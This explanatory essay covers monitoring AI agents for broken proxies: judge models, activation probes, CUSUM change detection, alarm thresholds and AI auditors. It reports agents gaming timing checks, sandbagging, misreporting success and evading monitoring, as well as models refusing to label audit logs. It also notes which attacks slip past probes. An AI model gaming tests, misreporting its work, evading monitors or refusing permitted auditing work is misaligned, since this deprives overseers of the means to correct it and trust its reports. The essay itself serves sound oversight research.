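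Developers already run judges on a large scale. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that has reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that people had reported, and others they had missed. This result does not show how many incidents both people and the system missed. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure the rate of missed cases on open-ended real traffic.

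Researchers have also used judges to estimate when a change began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge examines three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced points in a training run. The estimated onset is the earliest suspicious point that later points support. This is close to change-point detection, but it works in hindsight, so waiting for later evidence in live use would add to the detection delay. With 16 points, the estimate can also be off by around a fifteenth of the run.

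### When a CoinRun agent asks for help

An agent's uncertainty may be a useful warning sign, since it might be less sure what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but low uncertainty does not guarantee that it is pursuing its intended goal. Xie distinguishes confidence, which comes from the model's own probabilities or similar scores, from validity, which requires those scores to mean what they are supposed to under deployment conditions. A model can appear confident even when its scores are poorly calibrated to its success at the task. An agent that has learned a proxy may also be confident, with good reason, that its action will achieve the proxy, even if the action does not achieve the intended goal.

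*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested using an agent's uncertainty to decide when it should get help in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and an expert agent on levels where the coin was placed randomly. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose its next action for it.

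The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty. Two were the probability of the agent's most likely action and the probability of the action it sampled. Two more used the raw network scores used to compute those probabilities. The fifth was entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. They set the thresholds for asking for help using the training levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile led the agent to ask for help on about 20% of its steps.

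All five triggers did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent made most requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what differed from training. The researchers suggest that the agent became uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level did not end with the usual reward.

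They then tried anomaly detection with Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations into as small a sphere as possible, then scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. Running it on the raw game image barely improved on the uncertainty triggers, possibly because the coin occupies so few pixels. Running it on the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer worked better, but the resulting requests had no apparent connection to the coin's position.

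Asking for help at random clearly beat all five uncertainty triggers and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests come throughout the level, so some are early enough for the expert to steer the agent towards the coin.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers on levels with randomly placed coins to learn when to let the expert act. Both far outperformed every other method, but this approach is impractical because it requires access to the deployment conditions in advance. The controller that used the game image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal activity asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

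The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. That fits the results, but the evidence is indirect. The second controller may not have used information about the coin because ledges were an easier guide, and the experiment used only one layer of the network. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer.

The late requests may also be more useful to a change detector than they were to the agent. A request made at the wall comes too late to save that level. But if a detector receives one number per level, such as the agent's uncertainty at the end, a run of unusual values could show within a few levels that something has changed. The experiment didn't test this, and it would work only if the failure produced something the agent can observe, such as a level that doesn't end. The support agent gets no such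 sign, because its tickets close as usual.

### Why internal activity may contain no evidence

There is a mathematical reason why internal signals can fail. Suppose the agent's network is fixed and turns each input *x* into internal activity *h* = *f*(*x*). If P and Q are the distributions before and after the change, then

D(Q_h‖P_h) ≤ D(Q_x‖P_x).

The data-processing inequality means that the agent's internal activity can't provide more evidence of a change than its inputs do, and it may provide none.

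Sometimes a proxy stops tracking the goal without any change in the agent's inputs, as with the product change. The network then produces the same activity as before, so no classifier trained on that activity can detect the break. Even a perfect internal representation of "the customer's problem is solved" wouldn't help, because the network never receives evidence that the fix has stopped working. If the agent later sees repeat tickets or test results, its inputs change and its internal activity may change too.

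In the other case, the inputs change but the network discards the difference. An agent rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the wall during training can succeed without tracking the coin. If its internal activity is the same wherever the coin is, a monitor based on that activity can't detect that the coin has moved, though a monitor with access to the game image could. More generally, an agent that learned a proxy because it was simpler than the intended goal may never have learned the features that distinguish the two.

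An activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict some property, can also learn a proxy. Suppose the support team trains one to predict whether a problem is solved, using tickets from before the product change. Nearly all closed tickets were solved then, so the probe may learn to recognise tickets that are about to close. It will look accurate on the old data but fail for the same reason as the agent once tickets start closing without the problem being solved.

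*hacktrace* (2026), a study of coding agents that cheat on tests, labels attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones, because a monitor trained on one may not learn to detect the other. In the ticket example, a monitor of attempts might look for signs that the agent is trying to close a ticket quickly. The agent was already doing that before the product change, so the monitor's output would stay the same.

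Internal representations also have practical drawbacks. They are usually specific to each model, and a company that rents its agent from another firm may have no access to them. Xie recommends building monitors first on the observable record of prompts, responses and feedback, because that is the record analysts can audit, and treating internal representations as an optional refinement.

### Activation probes in production

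Where the network does represent the relevant property, probes have the large advantage of needing little extra computation. The model computes its internal activity anyway, so the developer only has to add a small classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what happens when a developer deploys probes. The probes it covers, from Google DeepMind, are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detecting a broken proxy is a different problem, but the difficulties with changing data are likely to carry over.

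The main difficulty was prompt length. A simple linear probe, which averages its score over every token (a word or piece of a word), missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. The long prompts placed the harmful request inside huge amounts of code. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 1,000 tokens gets only about 0.1% of the weight in the average.

Kramár and colleagues largely fixed this by changing how the probe combines its scores. Their chosen design takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training a more standard probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

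Other shifts remained difficult for the chosen probe, which missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Some alternatives produced too many false positives instead. One design wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. A change detector monitoring that probe's flags would raise an alarm as soon as customers began pasting in long log files.

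The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model that checks the uncertain cases. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. They chose thresholds by counting a false flag on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, since attacks are rare. They warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. The error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes miss.

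Other results on changing data are mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one set of maths problems and tested them on another, with the same underlying model. A standard probe had an AUROC of only 63.0%, while a probe that described the model's activity relative to a fixed set of reference examples reached 75.3%. On another task, the two methods did about equally well. *Legible Failures* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested probes that detect when a model mixes up which facts in its prompt belong together. In six models, a probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, when the vocabulary or the irrelevant text changed and when there was more interfering information. These were narrow changes to an artificial task, so they are a weaker test than live traffic.

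Changes in how a model is run can also affect a probe's verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and varied the batch size and numerical precision used to run the models, which slightly alters their internal activity. The probes' accuracy and ranking held up well. Two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the accuracy figures suggested, but the changes went equally in both directions. This noise should therefore have little effect on a detector that monitors the overall flag rate, but a team that investigates individual flags may find that some disappear when it reruns the same case.

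Retraining or compressing the model is a bigger risk. Developers often keep the old probe after updating a model, yet *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found no earlier systematic test of whether this works across routine kinds of update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways to check whether the old probe still works. The best method was to run the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update and measure how many it flagged at the threshold in use, which identified most of the damaging updates.

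A check on whether the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones missed most of the damaging updates. It can miss them because an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes many more harmless prompts over the threshold. A general test for any shift in the data found most of the damaging updates but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. For a team monitoring proxy breaks, the check on harmless prompts takes little enough compute to run at every update, and it helps distinguish a change in the probe from a change in the agent's work.

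### Matching signals to breaks

The table below covers three ways a proxy can stop tracking the intended goal. The agent may meet new situations, as when the coin moves; the same actions may stop achieving the goal, as after the product change; or the agent itself may change, as it can when training continues. The entries for the last two cases apply when the inputs stay the same.

| Signal | New situations | Same actions stop working | Agent changes | Delay and cost |
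| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-written task reward | Falls | Falls | Falls | Immediate if software can compute it |
| Audit labels | More failures, once the sample includes such cases | More failures | More failures | Hours to days; staff time |
| Later outcomes | Worsen | Worsen | Worsen | Days to years; often cheap |
| Action statistics | Change if the proxy leads to new actions | No change | Usually change | Immediate; almost free |
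| Disagreement with a trusted policy | Rises if the trusted policy still serves the goal | No change if both policies are out of date | Usually rises | Immediate; a second policy to run |
| Judge-model scores | Worsen if the transcript shows the failure | No change if the transcript looks normal | Worsen if the transcript shows the failure | Minutes; one model call per session |
| Agent's uncertainty | May rise, often after the mistake | No change | Unpredictable | Immediate; almost free |
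| Activation probes | May change if the network represents the relevant feature | No change until feedback reaches the agent | May change, but the probe itself may be out of date | Immediate; almost free |

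## The basic alarm rule and the trade-off between false alarms and delay

A team with a data stream that responds to the proxy break still has to decide when to raise an alarm. This decision is easiest to analyse when the observations are independent and the team knows their distribution before and after the change. For the audit labels, that means knowing that 10% of audited tickets are unsolved before the product change and 30% after it. Few teams will know the second figure in advance, but even those that do have to accept a longer delay to get fewer false alarms. The theory shows how much delay a given reduction in false alarms adds.

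### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Each observation *x* gets a score equal to the evidence it provides for a change, also called the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = ln [Q(x) / P(x)],

where P and Q are again the pre-change and post-change distributions. An unsolved ticket scores 1.099 and a solved one −0.251. After the change, the average score is the KL divergence of 0.154, but before it the average is 0.1 × 1.099 − 0.9 × 0.251, or −0.116. A running total of the scores therefore tends to fall until the change point and rise afterwards.

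The running total alone makes a poor detector. After 1,000 normal tickets it stands at about −116, and after the change it needs roughly 760 more tickets just to climb back to zero. Page's CUSUM rule avoids this by never letting the total go below zero:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ℓ(xₜ)), with W(0) = 0.

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold *b*.

The reset doesn't discard evidence the detector still needs. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that W is the running total minus its lowest value so far. W is also the largest total over all possible starting dates for the change. If the tickets since last Monday have a negative total, a change last Monday explains them worse than no change at all, so the detector can permanently drop that starting date. The last time W was zero also gives an estimate of the change point.

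The table below works through twelve tickets by hand. Its last column belongs to the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which comes up later.

| Ticket | Audit label | Score | CUSUM, W | Shiryaev–Roberts, R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Solved | −0.251 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Unsolved | +1.099 | 1.099 | 5.33 |
| 3 | Solved | −0.251 | 0.847 | 4.93 |
| 4 | Solved | −0.251 | 0.596 | 4.61 |
| 5 | Solved | −0.251 | 0.345 | 4.36 |
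| 6 | Solved | −0.251 | 0.093 | 4.17 |
| 7 | Solved | −0.251 | 0 | 4.02 |
| 8 | Unsolved | +1.099 | 1.099 | 15.1 |
| 9 | Unsolved | +1.099 | 2.197 | 48.2 |
| 10 | Solved | −0.251 | 1.946 | 38.3 |
| 11 | Unsolved | +1.099 | 3.045 | 117.8 |
| 12 | Solved | −0.251 | 2.793 | 92.4 |

The unsolved ticket at number 2 is no reason to suspect a change, since one in ten tickets normally goes unsolved, and five solved tickets cancel its effect on W. The cluster of unsolved tickets that starts at ticket 8 is more suspicious. If a change has happened, it most likely started at ticket 8. But W is still only 2.79, and a team that wants false alarms to be rare will set the threshold much higher.

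### Why delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL

A CUSUM detector with threshold *b* has an average run length (ARL) of at least e^b, so a threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 audited tickets before a false alarm. The short proof in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) splits the record into rounds, each starting with W at zero and ending when the total either falls back to zero or reaches *b*. Before the change, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) averages exactly 1, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 1. The running product of the ratios is therefore like money in a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, and its chance of ever reaching e^b is at most 1 in e^b. With this threshold, each round has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a false alarm and takes at least one ticket.

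After the change, the total has to climb to 9.21 and gains 0.154 per ticket on average, so the climb takes about 9.21/0.154, or 60 tickets. This is the formula behind the earlier delay estimates:

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / D(Q‖P).

Wald's identity gives the average time from the average gain, because the expected total at stopping equals the average gain per observation times the expected number of observations. The last ticket can push the total past the threshold, but by less than 1.099, so the average delay is at most about 67 tickets.

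Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. Each tenfold increase in the ARL raises the threshold by 2.30 and adds only 15 tickets to the delay. No other rule does much better. Xie and colleagues give a general lower bound, which Lai proved. As the required ARL grows, the worst-case average delay of any rule is at least ln(ARL)/D(Q‖P), apart from an error that becomes negligible relative to this bound.

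The next table converts this into days, assuming 50 audits a day. The last column shows how many extra customers are left with a broken product before the alarm if the agent closes 1,000 tickets a day.

| Unsolved rate after the change | Required ARL | KL divergence (nats) | Delay in audited tickets | Delay in days | Extra unsolved tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1,000 | 0.154 | 45 | 0.9 | 180 |
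| 30% | 10,000 | 0.154 | 60 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 30% | 1,000,000 | 0.154 | 90 | 1.8 | 360 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 0.044 | 207 | 4.1 | 415 |
| 12% | 10,000 | 0.0021 | 4,400 | 88 | 1,750 |

The size of the change affects the delay far more than the required ARL does. For small changes, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so halving the rise in the unsolved rate roughly quadruples the delay. Because the harm per day halves, the number of customers affected before the alarm roughly doubles. A rise to 12% leaves about seven times as many extra customers with a broken product before the alarm as a rise to 30% does, even though it is a milder fault.

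The figures in the 12% row are also for a detector built to detect a 12% unsolved rate. If it were built for 30%, its total would drift upwards only when the unsolved rate was above 18.6%. This is a problem when the form of the change isn't known in advance.

Auditing more tickets per day shortens the detection delay almost proportionally. With 100 audits a day, the team could keep the false alarm rate at one per 200 days by raising the ARL to 20,000 tickets. The delay would then be about 64 tickets, or 0.64 days instead of 1.2.

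### How accurate these figures are

The guarantee on the ARL is conservative, so the actual ARL can be much longer. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* reports simulations in which a CUSUM threshold that guarantees an ARL of only 13 produced an ARL of about 120. *Sequential change-point detection* also derives a sharper approximation, which accounts for the length of the rounds and the overshoot. For the ticket detector with a threshold of 9.21, this approximation puts the actual ARL at roughly 145,000.

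A team that needs an ARL of only 10,000 could lower the threshold to about 6.6, which would cut the delay from 60 tickets to about 43. The earlier batch rule with a threshold of five unsolved tickets has more frequent false alarms and a longer delay. To set the threshold, the team would simulate normal tickets and adjust it until the simulated ARL matches the target.

The delay is also an average, and individual delays vary widely. With a threshold of 9.21, the standard deviation is about 30 tickets, so around one alarm in twenty takes about twice the average time or longer. Published examples also vary widely. In the noisy stream from Xie and colleagues described earlier, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulation of the same change, which used a different rule and threshold, it came after about 500.

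### What a prior on the change point adds

CUSUM makes no assumption about when the change will happen. In the early 1960s Shiryaev solved a version of the problem in which the change point is random with a known distribution. In his model, each observation has the same small probability ρ of being the first one after the change, which gives the change point a geometric distribution. The detector tracks the probability *p* that the change has already happened, in two steps per observation:

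1. Allow for a change just before the new observation: p′ = p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Update on the observation with Bayes' rule: p = p′L / (p′L + 1 − p′), where L = Q(x)/P(x).

The rule raises an alarm when *p* reaches a threshold such as 0.99. Suppose the support team expects a break about once in every 1,000 audited tickets, so ρ = 0.001. After the twelve tickets in the table, *p* is about 8.5%.

This rule has the smallest possible average delay for a given probability of a false alarm, if the prior is right. Its threshold is also easier to interpret than an ARL. If the team raises an alarm when the probability of a break reaches 99%, at most 1% of its alarms will be false. But that figure depends heavily on ρ. If breaks are ten times rarer than the team assumed, the odds that an alarm is correct are about 10 to 1 instead of 99 to 1.

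As the permitted false-alarm probability α becomes small, the average delay grows like

|ln α| / (D(Q‖P) + |ln(1 − ρ)|).

So the prior works like a small amount of extra evidence per observation. Veeravalli and Banerjee checked the formula in simulations with ρ = 0.01 and a divergence of 0.5 nats. Cutting the false-alarm probability by a factor of 100, from 5.6 in ten thousand to 5.6 in a million, lengthened the average delay by 9.0 observations, from 18.6 to 27.6, as the formula predicts.

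For the support team, the prior contributes 0.001 nats per ticket. This hardly matters for a rise to 30%, which provides 0.154 nats per ticket, but it matters a lot for a rise to 12%, which provides only 0.0021. In the 12% case, each tenfold cut in the false-alarm probability adds about 740 tickets to the delay with the prior and 1,100 without it.

Shiryaev's rule can also raise an alarm because of the prior alone. Suppose the team applies it to the closure rate, which doesn't change when the proxy breaks. Every observation has L = 1, so *p* rises only with the number of tickets and passes 99% after 4,603 of them, whatever the agent is doing. If the prior is right, such an alarm will usually be correct, but its timing is fixed in advance, like that of a scheduled inspection.

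### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

A team with no idea how often breaks happen can let ρ shrink towards zero. After rescaling, Shiryaev's rule then becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts rule:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × L(xₜ), with R(0) = 0,

with an alarm when R reaches a threshold B. CUSUM keeps the evidence for the single most likely starting date, while R adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting date. This is why, in the table of twelve tickets, R is still at 4.02 after ticket 7 when W has gone back to zero.

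Before the change, R grows by 1 per ticket on average, because each new ticket adds one more possible starting date with an average ratio of 1. The average number of tickets before a false alarm therefore equals the average value of R at that alarm, which is at least B. Setting B = 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000. This guarantee is tighter than CUSUM's. Pollak's approximation, which *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) found very accurate, puts the ticket detector's actual ARL at about 15,000.

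In the same comparison, CUSUM had the shorter delay in the worst case, while Shiryaev–Roberts had the shorter delay when the change came long after monitoring started and the team restarted the detector after each false alarm. According to *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013), restarting in this way is reasonable if a false alarm does little harm compared with a unit of delay. A support team that can rule out a false alarm with an hour of extra audits is probably in this position. The two rules' delays agree to first order, so a team would gain more from monitoring a better stream than from choosing between them.

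### Two ways to define the worst delay

Without a prior, there is no single average delay, because the delay can depend on when the change happens and on the tickets that came before it. For example, the ticket detector needs about 40 more tickets if W is at 3 when the product changes, and about 60 if W is at zero.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, used the most demanding definition. For a rule with alarm time *T* and a change at observation *n*, his criterion is

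sup over *n* of ess sup E[(T − n)⁺ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁].

Here (T − n)⁺ is the delay, counted as zero if the alarm came before the change, and E is the average over what happens after the change. "Ess sup" takes the worst earlier history, ignoring histories with probability zero, and the outer "sup" takes the worst change point.

Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, averaged over the earlier history instead and counted only the runs with no false alarm before the change:

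sup over *n* of E[T − n | T ≥ n].

Lorden's value is never smaller than Pollak's. For CUSUM they are equal, because W is never below zero and the worst case is a change at the first observation. The worst delay is therefore easy to simulate by starting the stream with the post-change distribution and averaging the time to the alarm.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under his criterion, meaning that the ratio of its worst delay to the best possible one approaches 1 as the required ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved a stronger result for independent observations with known distributions. If CUSUM's threshold is set to meet the required ARL exactly, no rule that meets the same requirement has a smaller worst delay under Lorden's criterion, whatever the ARL.

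For his own criterion, Pollak proposed a Shiryaev–Roberts rule that starts from a random value of R instead of zero. Its worst delay exceeds the best possible by an amount that vanishes as the ARL grows. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) cites later work in which a carefully chosen fixed starting value did slightly better, so Pollak's rule is not exactly optimal.

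Lorden's criterion allows for changes triggered by events in the data, whereas Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria assume that the timing of the change does not depend on the data observed so far. Many statisticians consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic because it is based on the worst possible data history. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, cites this difference between the criteria to argue that they misread it.

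Lorden's assumption often seems more realistic for learned proxies. The agent that gathered shields caused its own shift by destroying the monsters, so the shift came right after a run of success. The support company might schedule a large product release after two weeks of audits that found few problems. The change would then tend to arrive when W is near zero, which is the worst case for CUSUM.

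Moustakides therefore warns that a simulation that picks change points at random, without regard to the data, favours rules designed for that assumption. A team comparing detectors should also test changes that follow unusually good stretches. He also considers the case where a change can happen only at events the observer can see, such as product releases, and expects a detector that uses those dates to outperform ordinary CUSUM.

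### What the average run length leaves out

An ARL of 10,000 tickets sounds like a promise of 200 quiet days at 50 audits a day, but it isn't one. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the probability of a false alarm within *t* observations is about

1 − exp(−t / ARL).

*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* found this approximation very good for CUSUM even at an ARL of about 120. With an ARL of 10,000 tickets, the chance of a false alarm is 14% in the first 30 days, 39% in the first 100 and 84% in the first year.

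False alarms can be more frequent in real streams than the formula predicts. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a change detector to blood tests from heart attack patients. With an ARL of about 180 measurements, the formula gives a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements, but the detector raised one for 39% of the patients who survived. With a higher threshold and an ARL of about 1,203, the formula gives 5%, but the detector raised a false alarm for 23% of the survivors. The study concludes that the survivors' potassium levels did change, but less than those of the patients who died. These alarms resemble the ones that a benign shift causes in an agent's stream, and raising the ARL did not eliminate them.

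The exponential formula also depends on the rule, because a rule can meet an ARL requirement and still raise many false alarms early. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows what a team can gain from such a rule. Its example is a control chart with an ARL of 100 that has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation and a stricter threshold afterwards. If the mean of the stream has already risen by one standard deviation when monitoring starts, this chart detects the change on the first observation 39% of the time. A chart with the same ARL and a constant 1% chance of a false alarm per observation does so 9% of the time. However, the first chart has a slightly longer worst-case delay, 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. A team that is mainly worried about a proxy that breaks on release day might accept the early false alarms, but it should choose them deliberately,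 since they can't be seen from the ARL alone.

An average can also hide differences between deployments. Suppose each deployment is equally likely to face either of two normal conditions, one with an ARL of 1,000 tickets and the other with an ARL of 1,000,000. The overall ARL is about 500,000, yet half the deployments get a false alarm every 20 days or so.

### Limiting the probability of an early false alarm

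One remedy is the stricter limit from Ramdas's theorem on detectability, which allows at most a *t*/γ chance of a false alarm in the first *t* observations. Ramdas proves that any rule that raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches γ meets this limit. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are such rules when the distributions are known, so a ticket detector that uses either one with a guaranteed ARL of 10,000 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in its first 500 tickets.

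This also gives a simple way to plan for a fixed period. Suppose the support team wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, which is 18,250 audited tickets. Setting γ = 18,250/0.05 = 365,000 is enough. The CUSUM threshold is then ln(365,000) = 12.8, and the delay is about 83 tickets, or 1.7 days. The team waits half a day longer for a real alarm than with the original detector, but is very likely to get through the year without a false one. That seems a good trade for a single stream, though a team that runs many detectors together needs even stricter thresholds.

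Manufacturers have a similar option. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) sets the limits of a chart for changes in variance so that the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 observations is 25%. This corresponds to an ARL of about 3,450 when the normal variance is known, but about 6,800 when it has to be estimated from a reference period, because the limits have to be wider and some runs become very long. Shorter reference periods make very early false alarms more likely, and an ARL target could easily fail to reflect this.

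For monitoring with no fixed end, any constant threshold eventually produces a false alarm with probability 1. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, avoid this with a CUSUM threshold that rises with the logarithm of time:

b(n) = ln [ζ(r) nʳ / δ],

where *n* is the number of observations so far, δ is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, *r* is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + … . With δ = 0.05 and *r* = 1.1, the ticket detector's threshold is 13.0 at ticket 1,000 and 15.5 at ticket 10,000. The delay for a rise to 30% grows from about 84 tickets to about 101. The detector becomes slowly less sensitive with age, which is awkward if the agent's environment is more likely to change later on.

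Huang and Veeravalli also replace the average delay with what they call latency, the number of observations within which the detector catches a change with a chosen probability, such as 95%, wherever the change point falls. A support team that has to handle breaks would probably find it more useful to know that the detector catches a break within three days 95% of the time than that the average delay is 1.2 days.

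*Discussion on "Is Average Run Length to False Alarm Always an Informative Criterion?"* (2008) argues that the limit on false alarms should instead apply over short stretches of data, because detection happens over a short stretch. For instance, the team might require that the chance of a false alarm in any one week be at most 2%, given that none has happened so far. Under the exponential approximation, at 350 audits a week, this corresponds to an ARL of about 17,300 tickets. The weekly limit would also rule out the fast-starting chart, which can have a 10% chance of a false alarm on its first observation.

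## Setting the threshold for many sessions at once

An ARL of 10,000 audited tickets is a round number. A team can choose a better one based on the work needed to investigate a false alarm, the harm done by each day of delay in detection and the number of streams it monitors.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

Suppose that investigating a false alarm costs *c*, that each observation of delay after a break costs *h*, and that a break starts with probability ρ at each observation. With an ARL of γ, false alarms cost about *c*/γ per observation. Each break costs *h* times the detection delay, which is roughly ln γ divided by the KL divergence *D*. The average cost per observation is therefore about

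c/γ + ρh · ln(γ)/D,

and it is lowest when

γ = cD / (ρh).

Say an investigation costs the support company $1,000. After the product change, the agent leaves 200 more customers a day with a broken product, or four for each audited ticket. If each of these customers costs the company $10, *h* is $40 per audited ticket. With one break per 1,000 audited tickets, the best ARL is 1,000 × 0.154 / (0.001 × 40), or 3,850 tickets.

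The team doesn't need to know its costs precisely. At the best ARL, false alarms and delay together cost about $120 a day. The total rises to $140 at an ARL of 1,000 tickets, $125 at 10,000 and $150 at 100,000.

Each benign shift also costs $1,000 to investigate, but benign shifts have little effect on the best threshold. If a benign shift lasts, a higher threshold usually only delays the alarm.

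### A thousand detectors on one clock

Suppose the agent holds 1,000 long conversations at once, each with its own detector. A checker marks every reply as right or wrong, and the error rate is 10% normally and 30% after a break. The conversations all advance together, one turn at a time. If each detector has an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 turns before a false alarm, the team can expect 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 false alarms per turn across all the conversations, or about one every ten turns.

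To get one false alarm per 10,000 turns from all the detectors together, each would need an ARL of 10 million turns. This raises the CUSUM threshold by ln(1,000), from 9.2 to 16.1, and the delay from 60 turns to 105. Accepting 75% more delay to cut false alarms by a factor of 1,000 is worthwhile in a stream that runs for months, but in a conversation that ends after 100 turns, the alarm will often come too late.

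The number of sessions doesn't change the best threshold if breaks occur separately in each session. A thousand sessions then produce a thousand times as many false alarms, but also a thousand times as many breaks, so the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay stays the same. The number of alarms staff can investigate is more likely to be the limit. If the team monitors *N* sessions of *T* turns a day and can investigate *F* false alarms a day, each detector needs an ARL of at least *NT*/*F*. With 1,000 sessions of 100 turns a day and two investigations a day, the ARL must be at least 50,000 turns, which gives a detection delay of about 70 turns.

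### How rare breaks change the share of real alarms

A detector with an ARL of γ produces about ργ real alarms for every false one, provided that the stream lasts long enough for it to catch each break. With an ARL of 10,000 observations, the share of alarms that are real falls quickly as breaks get rarer:

| Average gap between breaks | Real alarms per false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
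| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 observations | 10 | 91% |
| 10,000 observations | 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 observations | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 observations | 0.01 | 1% |

A team that sets its threshold by cost avoids this decline, because the best ARL grows in proportion to the gap between breaks. The number of false alarms per real one is then *h*/(*cD*), which doesn't depend on ρ. For the support company this ratio is 0.26, so 79% of alarms are real. If breaks came once per 100,000 tickets, the best ARL would be 385,000 tickets, and the delay would be 84 tickets instead of 54. A team that copied its threshold from a system where breaks are more common would get more false alarms per real one.

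A monitor that judges each session once can't wait for more evidence, so the reliability of its alarms depends heavily on how common the problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% of them contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% a severe case of an agent evading monitoring.

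Suppose an AI auditor reviews 100,000 sessions, catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

### How well AI auditors do

These error rates are close to what researchers have measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assembled 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks (METR, 2025). Reviewers checked 2,690 by hand for reward hacking, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and related behaviour. METR reported results at a false-positive rate of about 5%, which it estimated its researchers could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

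Some of the misses were obvious to a person. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that the measured time was a thousand times shorter. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10. METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, which leaves a team few thresholds to choose from.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with a prompt close to the original, using GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs, so the study has no results for them. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

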